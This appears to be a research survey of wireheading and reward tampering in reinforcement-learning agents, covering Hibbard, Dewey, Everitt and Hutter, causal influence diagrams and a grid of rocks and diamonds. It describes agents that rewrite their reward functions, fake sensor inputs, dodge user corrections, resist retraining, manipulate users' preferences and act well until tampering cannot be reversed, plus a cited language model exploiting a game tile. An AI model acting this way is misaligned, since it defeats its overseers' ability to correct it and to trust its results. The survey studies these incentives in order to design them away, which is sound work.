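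If wireheading isn't a mistake in the agent's reasoning, making the agent reason better won't prevent it. Everitt and Hutter observe that rewarding a moderately intelligent chess agent for winning is enough to make it try to win, but a more intelligent one notices that it can tamper with the reward sensor. The designer has to keep the sensor out of reach or give the agent a different goal.

### Scoring futures and scoring the world

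In ordinary reinforcement learning, a mechanism outside the agent scores what happens, and the agent predicts and maximizes those scores. In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed putting the scoring rule inside the agent. His observation-utility maximizer applies the rule directly to each future it predicts. If it considers rewriting the rule, it scores the resulting future with the current rule, so high scores from the new rule don't count in that future's favor.

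This removes the motive to edit the scoring rule, but the agent may still have a motive to corrupt the observations that the rule scores. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, deals with these by computing utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from everything it has done and observed. It then applies the utility function to the states of that model. If h is the agent's history, q its model and z a possible sequence of hidden states, the utility is

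u(h) = sum over z of P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

Here P(z | h, q) is the probability of those hidden states given the history, and u_q is the utility the designer attaches to them. Actions matter as well as observations, because an agent that remembers programming a delusion box can infer that its later observations give it no information about the world.

The bioreactor example shows how the designs differ. Suppose an agent can edit the code that turns sensor readings into a score, or heat a sensor that reads high when hot. Neither action affects how much chemical the vat produces.

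| Agent | What it scores | Gains by editing the code? | Gains by heating the sensor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximizer | The numbers it will receive | Yes | Yes |
| Observation-utility maximizer | The readings it will observe | No | Yes, unless its rule corrects for heat |
| Agent with model-based utility | The chemical it expects to be in the vat | No | No |

Hibbard got the idea from his own motives. His dogs are out of sight as he writes, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and thinks they are reasonably happy. He judges their happiness from his beliefs about the world, so he has reason to avoid anything that would make those beliefs wrong. He can still watch a film, because he knows that its images don't describe the real world.

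He tests the idea on two small simulated worlds. In the first, the agent scores a point whenever it matches a hidden bit, a value that is either true or false. The hidden bit repeats what a visible bit showed one step earlier. The visible bits follow a pattern that has a 1 percent chance of breaking at each step. After learning this, the agent can overwrite its observations, but it doesn't, because it would lose track of the hidden bit. In the second world, the agent must predict a visible bit that changes at random at most once every four steps. An agent that watches gets three predictions in four right and guesses the fourth, for an average score of 0.875, compared with 0.5 for an agent that overwrites its observations.

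### When a utility maximizer wireheads anyway

Hibbard acknowledges that two examples don't prove a general result. Both examples also depend on chance. In a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe the world, so model-based utility gives it no reason to keep its senses working. Deluding itself would then neither raise nor lower its utility, so some minor convenience could be enough to make it do so.

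Everitt and Hutter give a more general argument and a counterexample. They divide the state s into the condition of the sensors and everything else, which they call the inner state. If the utility function depends only on the inner state, two actions that differ only in their effect on the sensors have the same value, so the agent has no motive to tamper with the sensors. In chess, such a function would depend on the board and not on the sensor.

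Nothing in the definition of a utility maximizer requires a function of that kind. The sensors are part of the world, so what they report is a fact about the world, and a utility function can reward it. Let d_s be the change that the sensors in state s make to the principal's reward, and let u′ be the rule by which the principal issues it. Everitt and Hutter define

u(s) = d_s(u′(s))

This is a utility function over states. It gives its maximum value of 1 to every state in which the sensors always report 1, so an agent that maximizes it will wirehead. A reward maximizer is therefore a utility maximizer whose utility depends on the number its own sensors report. Defining utility over states instead of rewards helps only if the function depends on the right part of the state.

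If utility depends only slightly on the sensors, the harm is limited. Everitt and Hutter show that if tampering can change the utility of any state by at most ε, the value of an action differs by at most ε from what it would be if utility did not depend on the sensors. A chess-playing agent therefore won't sacrifice much on the board for the small gain from tampering.

The agent's model also has to be right. Hibbard replies in a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), that an agent with a bad model will have much simpler problems than wireheading, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair. This answers the worry about models that are bad in general, but it is less convincing for a model that is accurate nearly everywhere but wrong about, say, whether a photograph held in front of a camera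 changes the room. An agent that picks the action with the highest predicted utility will tend to pick actions whose utility its model overestimates.

### Pointing at the right part of the model

The main drawback of a utility maximizer is that someone must specify its utility function in terms the agent can apply. A person training a reward maximizer can give more reward when the results are better, without explaining why. A utility maximizer evaluates states using its own internal representation of them. Everitt and Hutter note that this representation may be opaque to its designers, as in a neural network, and that a goal such as making people happy is vague even before anyone tries to express it in that representation.

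A designer can program the model and the utility function together for chess, but an agent in the physical world has to learn its model. Hibbard suggests giving this agent descriptions to match against the model it learns. For example, a utility function might be 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, with text, images and recordings to identify John Smith. If nothing in the model matches the descriptions, the agent fails or keeps looking.

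A plausible but wrong match could be worse than no match. Medical records usually agree with a patient's health, so the description "John Smith is healthy" might attach to the part of the model that represents his records. The agent would then have a reason to falsify them, which would reproduce Everitt and Hutter's counterexample by accident. A designer who can't read the model may be unable to tell the right match from the wrong one until the agent acts. Dewey proposed value learners, which infer the utility function from evidence, to avoid having to write it down in advance.

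Abram Demski, who studies the theory of such agents, divides wireheading into an easy and a hard problem. In the easy problem, the designer already has a function that scores what the agent observes, and must keep the agent from tampering with it. Observation-utility maximizers solve this problem. A reward maximizer pursues high output from whatever function is in the scoring module, while an observation-utility maximizer pursues what the function now in the module scores highly. Demski compares this to the difference between mentioning a word and using it.

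In the hard problem, the designer has no such function to install. The standard may be a person's judgment, for example, and the agent should satisfy that person without manipulating them into being easier to satisfy. Demski doubts that making the agent uncertain about its utility function is enough, and knows of no design change that would solve the hard problem as neatly as Dewey's solves the easy one. Corrupted observations are another difficulty. Demski thinks a model-based utility function handles delusion boxes that the agent recognizes, but leaves open what to do about those its model misses.

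Even an agent with the right function installed can face the hard problem if it has to estimate the function's output. Demski imagines an AI that is meant to do whatever an idealized human society would decide after careful thought. If that society would build a simulation containing a copy of the AI, and the copy could take control of the society's decisions, the AI could make its own goal easier to achieve by choosing what the copy does.

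### A learner that wireheads when it doesn't pay

These arguments describe agents that choose the best action by their own formula. A learning algorithm only adjusts behavior in response to past rewards and may settle on something worse. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether such an algorithm would wirehead even when a better option existed.

The agents worked in two small grid worlds. In the main one, DoorKey, an agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Reaching the goal earns up to 1 point, with fewer points for slower runs. A second reward imitates hunger and its relief. The agent has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows over time, and the matching event reduces it. The drive D is the sum of the squared needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. At each step, the second reward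 is the amount by which D falls. Over an episode, these rewards add up to the starting D minus the final D, so the agent can earn at most 0.75 from them.

In some runs, Metoyer also gave the agent a button that reset all three needs to zero. Agents trained with proximal policy optimization, a widely used algorithm, learned DoorKey in 71 of 80 runs without the button and 2 of 80 with it. In the other world, the figures were 20 of 20 without the button and 0 of 20 with it.

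The reward didn't favor this result. An agent that never reaches the goal can earn at most 0.75 in total. After the experiments, Metoyer computed the returns of successful routes on 200 layouts of each world. With the button available, the best of these routes on each layout earned at least 1.46 by pressing the button once or twice and then solving the task. The trained DoorKey agents earned about 0.7.

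Wireheading here fails by the standard of the agent's own reward, so we can call it an error without referring to a principal. The best route still includes one or two presses, which raise the reward without helping with the task. Only a principal who wanted the needs to reflect real progress would object to them.

The agents' choices among the seven available actions stayed close to random, so it would also be misleading to describe them as fixated on the button. In two of the four DoorKey settings, they pressed it less often than a random agent would. Metoyer reports that the algorithm failed to learn the task and that its rate of pressing adjusted to how fast the needs grew.

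In one DoorKey setting, Metoyer also tried charging for each press:

| What the agent received | Runs that learned the task, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 11 |
| Task reward and needs, no button | 20 |
| The same with a free button | 1 |
| The same with a cost of 0.01 per press | 3 |
| The same with a cost of 0.1 per press | 20 |
| The same with a cost of 1 per press | 20 |

The extra reward helped the agent considerably until the agent could give it to itself. After that, the agent did better without it. A penalty of 0.1 was enough to stop the pressing, though Metoyer had predicted it would be too low.

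Metoyer suggests, but hasn't tested, that the button makes random behavior too rewarding. An agent that picks among seven actions at random presses the button about 91 times in a full episode. That would keep its needs near zero and earn most of the 0.75 before it has learned anything. Frequent small rewards for relief may then drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal. The experiments covered only two simple tasks and one algorithm. Metoyer also didn't vary the setting that encourages the algorithm to keep its choices random, which could matter a great deal for agents whose choices stayed random.

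## Reward tampering and designs that remove the motive for it

Metoyer could stop the pressing by penalizing it, because Metoyer had built the button and knew where it was. But a designer can't penalize forms of interference that nobody has thought of. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) therefore looked for designs that give an agent nothing to gain from interfering with its reward. They expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around locks and encryption, whereas an agent with no motive to tamper should stay safe in this respect as it becomes more capable.

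### Two reward functions and two kinds of tampering

A standard Markov decision process has one reward function. Everitt and colleagues use two, the intended function Θ* and the function Θₜ that the machinery implements at time t. In state Sₜ they give

Intended reward: R(Sₜ; Θ*)

Observed reward: R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

Here R is a fixed template, and Θ fills in details such as how many points a diamond is worth. The agent receives the observed reward. The implemented function has a time index because the user may correct it and the agent may alter it.

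The user hopes Θₜ will eventually match Θ*, provided certain conditions hold. For example, the agent must not change the source code or interfere with the feedback that trains the reward function. An agent tampers with its reward function if it influences the function by breaking one of these conditions. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right moves, so a capable agent could use it to rewrite the score. An agent that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer might write its own update.

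In input tampering, the agent leaves the reward function intact but gives it false information. For example, if a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have arrived, it can collect its reward without moving, because the code that rewards arrival is correct but receives the wrong coordinates. Neither kind of tampering includes exploiting a badly chosen reward function.

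### The path test

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximizes and circles for everything else. A solid arrow from X to Y means X may affect Y, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use these diagrams to ask whether an agent has a reason to control some variable X as a means to reward. Imagine that the agent's decision stays the same, but X alone takes the value it would have had under another decision d. If the expected reward changes under every optimal policy, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X:

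E[U with X as d would have made it] ≠ E[U]

They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to a reward.

One example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Posts affect clicks directly, but they also affect the user's opinions, which affect later clicks. The system may therefore gain by changing users' opinions in ways that make them more predictable. The designers could instead reward the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. Changing the user's opinions would then not affect the reward, but the system would still have a reason to recommend posts that the user would like.

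The test can rule out a motive but can't establish one, because an arrow in the diagram shows only that an influence is possible. The test doesn't measure how strong a motive is, and it can make a dangerous design look safe if the diagram omits an arrow that belongs there. It also doesn't show what a particular agent is trying to do. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes an incentive, which depends on whether optimal policies would gain from controlling a variable, from an intention, which depends on why the agent chose its policy.

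When the agent can change its own reward function, its first action A₁ can raise its next reward R₂ along two paths:

A₁ → S₂ → R₂

A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂

The user wants the agent to take the path through the state S₂, which leads to reward by getting the task done. The path through Θ₂ gives the agent a motive to tamper, so a good design removes that path and keeps the one through S₂.

### Rocks and diamonds

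Everitt and colleagues compare designs in a small grid where an agent can push two rocks and a diamond into a goal area. At each step its observed reward is

Rₜ = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

Each of the two parameters has a tile on the grid that switches it between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on it. Stepping on a third tile, the user tile, sets the parameters to the values the user intends, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. These values are reversed at the start. The agent has a wall on one side and the user tile on another, so the direct route to the rocks and the diamond crosses the user tile, though the agent can walk around it. The user requires that the agent not walk around the user or visit the parameter tiles.

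| In the goal area | Reward per step at the start | After the user's correction | With both parameters at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both rocks | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| The diamond and both rocks | 1 | −1 | 3 |

A standard agent maximizes the rewards it will actually receive. It sets both parameters to +1 and collects everything for 3 points a step, which the user would score at −1. It also has to stay off the user tile afterwards, because a correction would undo the tampering. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) extends Ring and Orseau's point about self-preservation to agents that have not yet tampered but expect to. Such an agent already has a reason to gain enough control that nobody can reverse the tampering, and to behave well until then to avoid suspicion.

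The standard agent's behavior in the grid is tampering only if someone designates the parameter tiles as a reward function and intends that function to reward diamonds. Everitt and colleagues stress that tampering with a reward function "cannot be determined in a standard MDP", or Markov decision process. The grid can be described as a standard MDP if the state includes the two parameters as well as the positions of the objects. The reward is then a fixed function of the state, and stepping on a parameter tile is an ordinary good move, like picking up a key that opens a door.

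*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reports a collapse like the one Metoyer found. With a different reward, adding a free reset action cut successful runs from 20 of 20 to 4 of 20. Here too, the action is tampering only if someone meant the reward to track something that a reset doesn't change.

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) presents a simulator built around this distinction. Most simulators deliver reward through a channel that the agent can't touch. REALab has no such channel, and can store the reward as the distance between two blocks in the simulated room. If the agent pushes one block, the reading is wrong until the next update, but if it pushes the other, which serves as the reference point, later readings are wrong too. That distance counts as reward only because the agent's designer chose to read it that way.

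Kumar and colleagues separate reward as evaluation, which defines the task, from reward as feedback, which the agent learns from. This closely matches the difference between the preference reading and the signal reading. They measure tampering by comparing the blocks with a true reward function that the agent can't influence. In a simulator, the researcher can write that function down, but for a personal assistant it would have to represent the user's idealized preferences before any manipulation, which nobody has access to.

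### Judging the future by the present reward function

One remedy goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 described agents that could rewrite any part of their own code. At time k, the agent scores every future state with the reward function it has now:

Standard agent: sum over t of R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

Current-reward-function agent: sum over t of R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

Only the index on Θ differs. Dewey's observation-utility maximizer follows this rule. The agent might score better if Θₖ were different, but Θₖ is already in place when it acts. To work this way, the agent must be able to query the reward function about states it only imagines.

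If the reward function changes, the agent will use the new one at the next step, so it may start collecting rocks and later push them aside to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this time inconsistency (TI) and describe two ways an agent can handle it when planning.

A TI-considering agent predicts that its later actions will serve its later reward functions. At the start, rocks are worth +1 and diamonds −1. If the agent crosses the user tile, it will later collect the diamond, which is worth −1 a step under its current reward function. If it walks around the user, it will collect both rocks for 2 points a step. It therefore avoids the user and gathers rocks. It leaves the parameter tiles alone, but it still tampers, because it has escaped a correction the user was counting on. On the diagram, the motive is now a longer path, A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃, in which the reward function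 matters because it determines the agent's next action.

A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its current reward function would govern all its later actions. It expects to collect two rocks whether or not it crosses the user tile, so it has no reason to avoid the tile. It takes the direct route, the user corrects the parameters, and the agent gathers the diamond.

This success depends partly on the map, because the TI-ignoring agent neither avoids correction nor looks for it. If the user tile were in a far corner, the agent would gather rocks.

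An earlier paper by Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, shows another cost of ignoring changes. A chess agent enters its moves as text and discovers a bug that lets it enter a command setting its utility to 1 in every situation. The paper compares three agents:

| How the agent scores a future | What it does about the command | Main risk |
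|---|---|---|
| By the utility function it will have then | Enters it, for the maximum score | Caring only about its own survival |
| By its present function, ignoring effects on its later play | Has no preference either way | Damaging itself by accident |
| By its present function, expecting its later play to change | Refuses, because it would stop trying to win | Resisting changes its designers want |

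A TI-ignoring agent is indifferent to changes in its reward function, so a user can correct it, but it also has no reason to protect a good reward function from a faulty update. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice of design depends on whether it matters more to guard the function against accidents or to let the user change it.

In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter report experiments on an earlier version of the grid. The reward function initially rewarded diamonds, as intended, but the agent could push a word to make it reward rocks, which were more plentiful. A standard agent quickly learned to push the word. An agent that followed its current reward function received less reward but did much better at collecting diamonds. Because the function was right from the start, the experiments couldn't show the harm of preserving a wrong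 one. The 2021 grid starts with the wrong function, which is why the two ways of planning lead to different results there.

### Learning what the user intended

A direct learning agent tries to satisfy the intended reward function, Θ*, rather than maximize the implemented reward. It treats Θ* as an unknown fact and the user's corrections as evidence about it. The agent's actions have no causal effect on Θ*, so it can't tamper with the function it is trying to satisfy. One such design is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a machine pursue a goal that only the person knows.

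In the grid, this agent visits the user as soon as possible, provided it knows that the user's update is trustworthy. Suppose it initially assigns an 80 percent probability to the user wanting rocks and not diamonds, and 20 percent to the reverse. Collecting both rocks without asking gives an expected 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 points a step, and collecting the diamond gives 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6. If the agent asks first, it can expect 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. Stepping on the parameter tiles gains it nothing, because doing so neither changes nor reveals what the user wants.

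A true direct learner has to score each imagined future using what it would have learned by the end of that future. Everitt and colleagues warn that it is easy to program the agent to score every plan by its current best guess about Θ* instead, which makes it TI-ignoring. By that guess, no plan is worth more than 1.2, including the plan to ask, so the agent sees no benefit in asking.

A counterfactual agent instead scores the actual states with what the implemented reward function would have become if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy, π_safe. In the grid, π_safe could be to walk to the user and stay there. Once the agent has learned from exploration how the user corrects the parameters, it can predict that π_safe would have led to a function that rewards diamonds, so it gathers the diamond.

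Neither learner gains by rigging, which means steering which function it infers. Both may still want more information, which is usually good because it leads them to find out what the user wants. But the same motive could lead an agent to interrogate the user by force. Both can also prepare for several possible corrections, which may make them more careful about side effects than a TI-ignoring agent.

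### What the designs assume

The arguments about motives rest on three assumptions, each of which corresponds to arrows missing from the diagrams:

- Private: the reward function affects the world only through what the agent does.
- Uninformative: the reward function provides no information about how the world will develop.
- State-based: the reward for a given time depends on the state at that time, and not on which reward function is in place then.

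For direct learning, the same assumptions apply to the data the user provides. The failures in the table illustrate weaknesses that Everitt and colleagues identify.

| Design | What it assumes | Remaining motive | One way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI-considering | Private, uninformative, state-based | To preserve the reward function | An owner finds an error, and the agent avoids the update that would fix it |
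| TI-ignoring | Private, state-based | None concerning the reward function | A faulty update overwrites a good function, and the agent does nothing to stop it |
| Direct learning | All three, and a correct model of how the user's data relate to the user's wishes | To make the data more informative | A frightened user approves of everything, and the agent takes the approval as sincere |
| Counterfactual | All three, and users who respond in the same way under π_safe | To learn more about the hypothetical function | A robot breaks a vase and its owner adds a penalty, which the robot ignores because nothing would have broken under π_safe |

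The assumptions can also fail. The privacy assumption fails if other parties can inspect the reward function. A negotiating agent might then rewrite its own function to convince a partner that it will cooperate. The assumption that the function is uninformative fails if the user's reaction to a change would reveal something useful, such as whether anyone is watching. A bonus for running the latest reward software breaks the state-based assumption, because it gives the agent a direct reason to change that software.

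A more basic difficulty arises when the reward function is a person's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would come to want them if a system kept showing them. The first one he sees is worth −100 to him and each later one +100. A system that scores each moment by Bob's preferences at that moment will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead, while one that sticks to his initial preferences won't. But if Bob already believes the theories when the latter system first learns his preferences, it will keep him that way, even if he later changes his mind.

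An assistant that sticks to a person's initial preferences can also change that person. Carroll and colleagues borrow a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, where he loses 10 points a step by his new standards. The path test does not detect the change in his preferences because it is a side effect, and *Agent Incentives* excludes side effects from its definition of an incentive. Scoring outcomes by the preferences he would have had without the assistant, an idea close to the counterfactual design, gives the same result. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either encourages influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be practical.

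This doesn't refute the 2021 results, which concern whether an agent gains by controlling its reward function. But an agent with no motive to change someone's preferences may still change them, and people care about the change whatever caused it.

Designers can also weaken the motive by limiting how far ahead an agent optimizes. *MONA* (2025) describes a training method that rewards each action for its immediate result plus an overseer's estimate of how much it will help later. Because later rewards don't reinforce earlier actions, the agent has no reason to learn to interfere with its reward now for a payoff many steps later. Interference that pays off at once remains possible. Carroll and colleagues point out that short horizons can also hide harm, since a recommender that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait even if it drives users away.

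### Tampering with the inputs

Judging the future by the present reward function doesn't prevent input tampering, because such tampering leaves the function unchanged. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with another version of the grid, where the agent and the reward function share a camera that shows only four tiles. By visiting a special tile, the agent can add a fake diamond to the camera's view. It gets the most reward by filling the view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. The tampering follows the path A₁ → Θ₂ᴼ → O₂ → R₂, where Θᴼ is the relation between the world and the observation O.

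Identifying input tampering also requires designating an intended range for the relation between the observation and the things that matter for the task. The agent changes what the camera shows whenever it turns, but it tampers only when it pushes that relation outside the intended range. A camera with a photograph in front of it still accurately shows the photograph, and the image is misleading only when used as evidence about diamonds.

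An agent that shares a camera with its reward function has somewhat less motive to cover the lens, because it would no longer see where it is going. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can cover that one and still see.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) found behavior that fits this pattern in Tomato Watering, a game in which one tile makes every tomato look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on the observed reward but only 3.41 on a hidden score based on the tomatoes' real condition. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both. The prompts didn't describe the reward or the goal, so the gap is weak evidence that GPT-5-mini was trying to deceive its reward function. In another game, a model earned a high safety score only because it mistook an interruption tile for something to collect.

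One remedy is to base the reward on the whole history of actions and observations. In the grid, the function could give reward only if the agent steps up, steps right and then stops, since those moves bring the real diamond to the goal. A function like this exists whenever a fixed policy reliably does the task. But a designer who already knows the right moves could simply program them. Everitt and colleagues therefore want a function that detects from the history whether the task is done, which is much harder to write. A history-based function also can't prevent tampering with the function itself, because the original can't penalize anything once the agent has replaced it.

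Hibbard's remedy, the other one, makes the reward depend on the agent's beliefs about the world. Everitt and colleagues examine what happens when the agent's model changes. Suppose a model represents 90 percent confidence that the diamond is in the goal area as (0.9, 0.1), and the reward function reads the first number. After retraining, the model might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). The function would then reward the opposite of what it rewarded before, though nothing in the world has changed. A TI-considering agent therefore has a reason to preserve its model, perhaps by resisting further training. A TI-ignoring agent has no motive to influence its future models if they are private and the reward function is fixed.

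Two further conditions must hold. The reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent can gain reward by entering a belief state that the function misreads. The beliefs must also track what matters for the task. A model that learns only to predict observations has to represent the real diamonds only if a later observation could reveal them. In the grid, a later observation can reveal them, because trying to add a fifth fake object clears the view. If the pictures stayed on the lens forever, the model could predict everything the agent would see while losing track of the diamonds.

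Under these assumptions, an agent that combines belief-based rewards with TI-ignoring planning has no motive for either kind of tampering. Its designers still have to make the reward function refer to the right part of a learned model.

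## Reward as evidence of what someone wants

The signal reading and the preference reading are compatible. The reward an agent receives may be a signal that carries information about an unknown utility function, usually the principal's. An agent built on this idea tries to satisfy that function and uses the reward to learn what it is. Doctors use thermometers in the same way. A doctor wants the patient to recover, so cooling the thermometer to get a lower reading would be pointless.

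An agent that treats reward as evidence of what its principal wants may have no motive to wirehead, because faking the evidence doesn't change what the principal wants. But it could still have one, depending on how it interprets rewards that it has influenced.

### Value learners

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argued that reinforcement learning can only produce agents that maximize expected reward, a goal that doesn't match human goals. Dewey's alternative, the value learner, starts with a set of possible utility functions and a rule for what counts as evidence about which one is right. Let h be a complete history of the agent's actions and observations, up to the end of the period it plans for. The value of an action a is

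V(a) = sum over h of P(h | a) × [sum over U of P(U | h) × U(h)]

P(h | a) is the probability that action a leads to h, given everything that has happened so far. P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right utility function if h happens. Like the direct learner in the grid of rocks and diamonds, the agent scores each possible future using the beliefs it would have at the end of that future, so it can account for the benefit of asking before it acts.

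The part of the formula in square brackets gives a single number for each history. The blog post *Value learners & wireheading* points out that a value learner therefore has one fixed utility function over histories, however much its beliefs change. That function depends on the rule P(U | h), which the formula doesn't require to track anyone's wishes. If the rule treats whatever the owner says as decisive, the agent may gain by controlling what the owner says. The post's proposed test is whether the agent would expect to gain by pressing a magic button that rewrites human brains.

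A designer could prevent the agent from tampering with the evidence by collecting all of it before the agent acts. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes such an arrangement, in which the agent doesn't know the designer's true reward function and the designer supplies a set of choices between pairs of partial histories. Because the designer makes these choices in advance, they can't correct mistakes discovered later.

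### Learning from the reward itself

In the paper that supplied the chess agent's two value functions, Everitt and Hutter describe a value learner that uses reward as evidence of what someone wants. They call this design value reinforcement learning. It is meant to be as easy to train as a reward maximizer but to optimize the state of the world, as a utility maximizer does.

The design involves four quantities:

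| Quantity | Meaning | Chess example |
|---|---|---|
| True utility function, u* | What the principal wants, which the agent doesn't know | A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1 |
| Inner reward, ř = u*(s) | The principal's verdict on state s, which the agent doesn't see | −1 for a lost game |
| Delusion function, d_s | What the sensors in state s do to the verdict | A rewired sensor turns every verdict into 1 |
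| Observed reward, r = d_s(ř) | The number the agent receives | 1 |

The agent has one set of beliefs, B, about which state an action leads to and which reward arrives there, and another, C, about what the principal wants. B also appears in the reward maximizer's formula. C(u) is the probability that u is the true utility function, and C(r | s) is the total probability of all the functions that give state s the value r. If s is a state in which a rewired sensor always reports 1, B(1 | s) is close to 1, but C(1 | s) may be only 1/3 if the agent has no idea which of the three possible values the principal would give s.

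When the agent receives r in state s, it updates its beliefs about the principal with Bayes' rule:

C(u | s, r) = C(u) × C(r | s, u) / C(r | s)

Ideally the agent would learn from the inner reward. It can't see that reward, so Everitt and Hutter have it treat the observed reward as if it were the inner one. C(r | s, u) is then 1 if u(s) = r and 0 otherwise, which means that a single reading eliminates every function that disagrees with it. The value of an action is

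V(a) = sum over s, r and u of B(s | a) × B(r | s) × C(u | s, r) × u(s)

This agent is a reward maximizer. After it receives r, the only functions left are those that give the state a value of r, so averaging u(s) over them gives r. The agent's formula then becomes the reward maximizer's, the sum of B(s | a) × B(r | s) × r.

An agent that treats every reward reading as accurate evidence of what someone wants behaves exactly like an agent that wants reward for its own sake.

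Everitt and Hutter give an example with two possible results, a neutral position and a loss. The function u₁ assigns 0 to the neutral position and −1 to the loss, while u₂ assigns them 0 and 1. The true function is u₁, and the agent's beliefs are C(u₁) = 2/3 and C(u₂) = 1/3. The agent can choose either result and can set its sensor however it likes.

If the agent loses on purpose and fixes the sensor at 1, it will conclude that u₂ is certain, because a reward of 1 for a loss is impossible under u₁. The value of this plan is 0 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = 1. The neutral position is worth 0 under both functions, so the agent prefers to lose and fabricate evidence that the principal wanted it to lose. Everitt and Hutter warn that agents that learn from a person's actions or advice could have the same problem, because they too could alter their evidence to favor a utility function that is easier to satisfy.

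The agent's reasoning is inconsistent because it predicts the sensor's reading with B but interprets it with C, and B and C differ on what a rigged sensor does. Before it acts, the agent is certain that the rigged sensor will report 1 whatever the principal wants, so the reading can't teach it anything about the principal. Yet it plans to treat the reading as decisive evidence of the principal's preferences.

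### Conservation of expected ethics

To fix this, Everitt and Hutter adapt a principle from Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015). Armstrong imagines an agent that gives equal probability to two moral views, that cakes are valuable and that deaths are valuable. The agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which view is right. Suppose it already knows that the answer would be "cake." If it asks, it will value only cakes, bake one and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it will stay undecided, cause three deaths and expect 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it avoids asking. If cakes had been easier to produce than deaths, it would have chosen to ask.

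A consistent reasoner can't treat ordinary facts like this. Someone who knows that a reliable forecast will predict rain should already expect rain. More generally, a person's present probability for a claim has to equal the average of the probabilities they might hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely each one is. Armstrong applies the same requirement to values and calls it conservation of expected ethics. For every utility function u and every action a,

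E[P(u is correct) after a] = P(u is correct) now

The agent can still learn. If it gives u a probability of 0.5, it can ask a question whose answer will move this probability to 0 or 1, provided it considers the two answers equally likely. But it can't choose an action in order to push its beliefs in a particular direction.

Armstrong found that this condition isn't strong enough. Suppose the agent doesn't yet know whether cakes or deaths are easier to make, but will find out before it acts. It can make three of whichever is easy or one of whichever is hard. If it thinks each is equally likely to be the moral option, it will make three of the easy one, for an expected score of 1.5. If a reliable source told it that the moral option is the hard one, it would make one of that option and score only 1, so it would rather not hear this. The message satisfies the condition, because cakes and deaths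 are equally likely to be hard and the average belief in each stays at 0.5. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any fact, such as "cakes are hard." This solves the problem, but Armstrong didn't know how to build an agent that meets the stronger condition and thought it might be too strict to be useful.

### A constraint that removes the motive

Everitt and Hutter limit the agent to actions for which its two sets of beliefs agree. An action is consistency-preserving if, for every state s it might lead to and every reward r,

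B(r | s) = C(r | s)

The probability of receiving a reward of r, B(r | s), must equal the probability that the principal values the state at r, C(r | s). Losing with the sensor fixed at 1 fails this test, because B(1 | s) is 1 and C(1 | s) is 1/3. The designer only needs to be able to get the agent's probabilities, and doesn't have to list the possible forms of tampering or find the part of the agent's model that represents its sensors.

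Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent restricted to these actions has no motive to wirehead. The proof begins with the beliefs about u that the agent can expect to have after it receives its reward:

sum over r of B(r | s) × C(u | s, r) = sum over r of C(r | s) × C(u) × C(r | s, u) / C(r | s) = C(u)

The constraint allows C(r | s) to replace B(r | s), and it then cancels with the denominator. What remains is C(u) times the sum of C(r | s, u) over all rewards, which is 1. The agent's expected future belief therefore equals its present belief, as conservation of expected ethics requires. Substituting this into the value formula gives

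V(a) = sum over s and u of B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s)

The agent ranks the permitted actions by how good their results are according to its current beliefs about the principal. The ranking no longer includes the observed reward as a term.

In the chess example, losing with a working sensor is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent chooses the neutral position:

| Action | Value without the constraint | Value with the constraint |
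|---|---|---|
| Neutral position, working sensor | 0 | 0 |
| Loss, working sensor | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Loss, sensor fixed at 1 | 1 | Not permitted |

The constraint leaves the values of the honest actions as they were and removes the one action that beat them.

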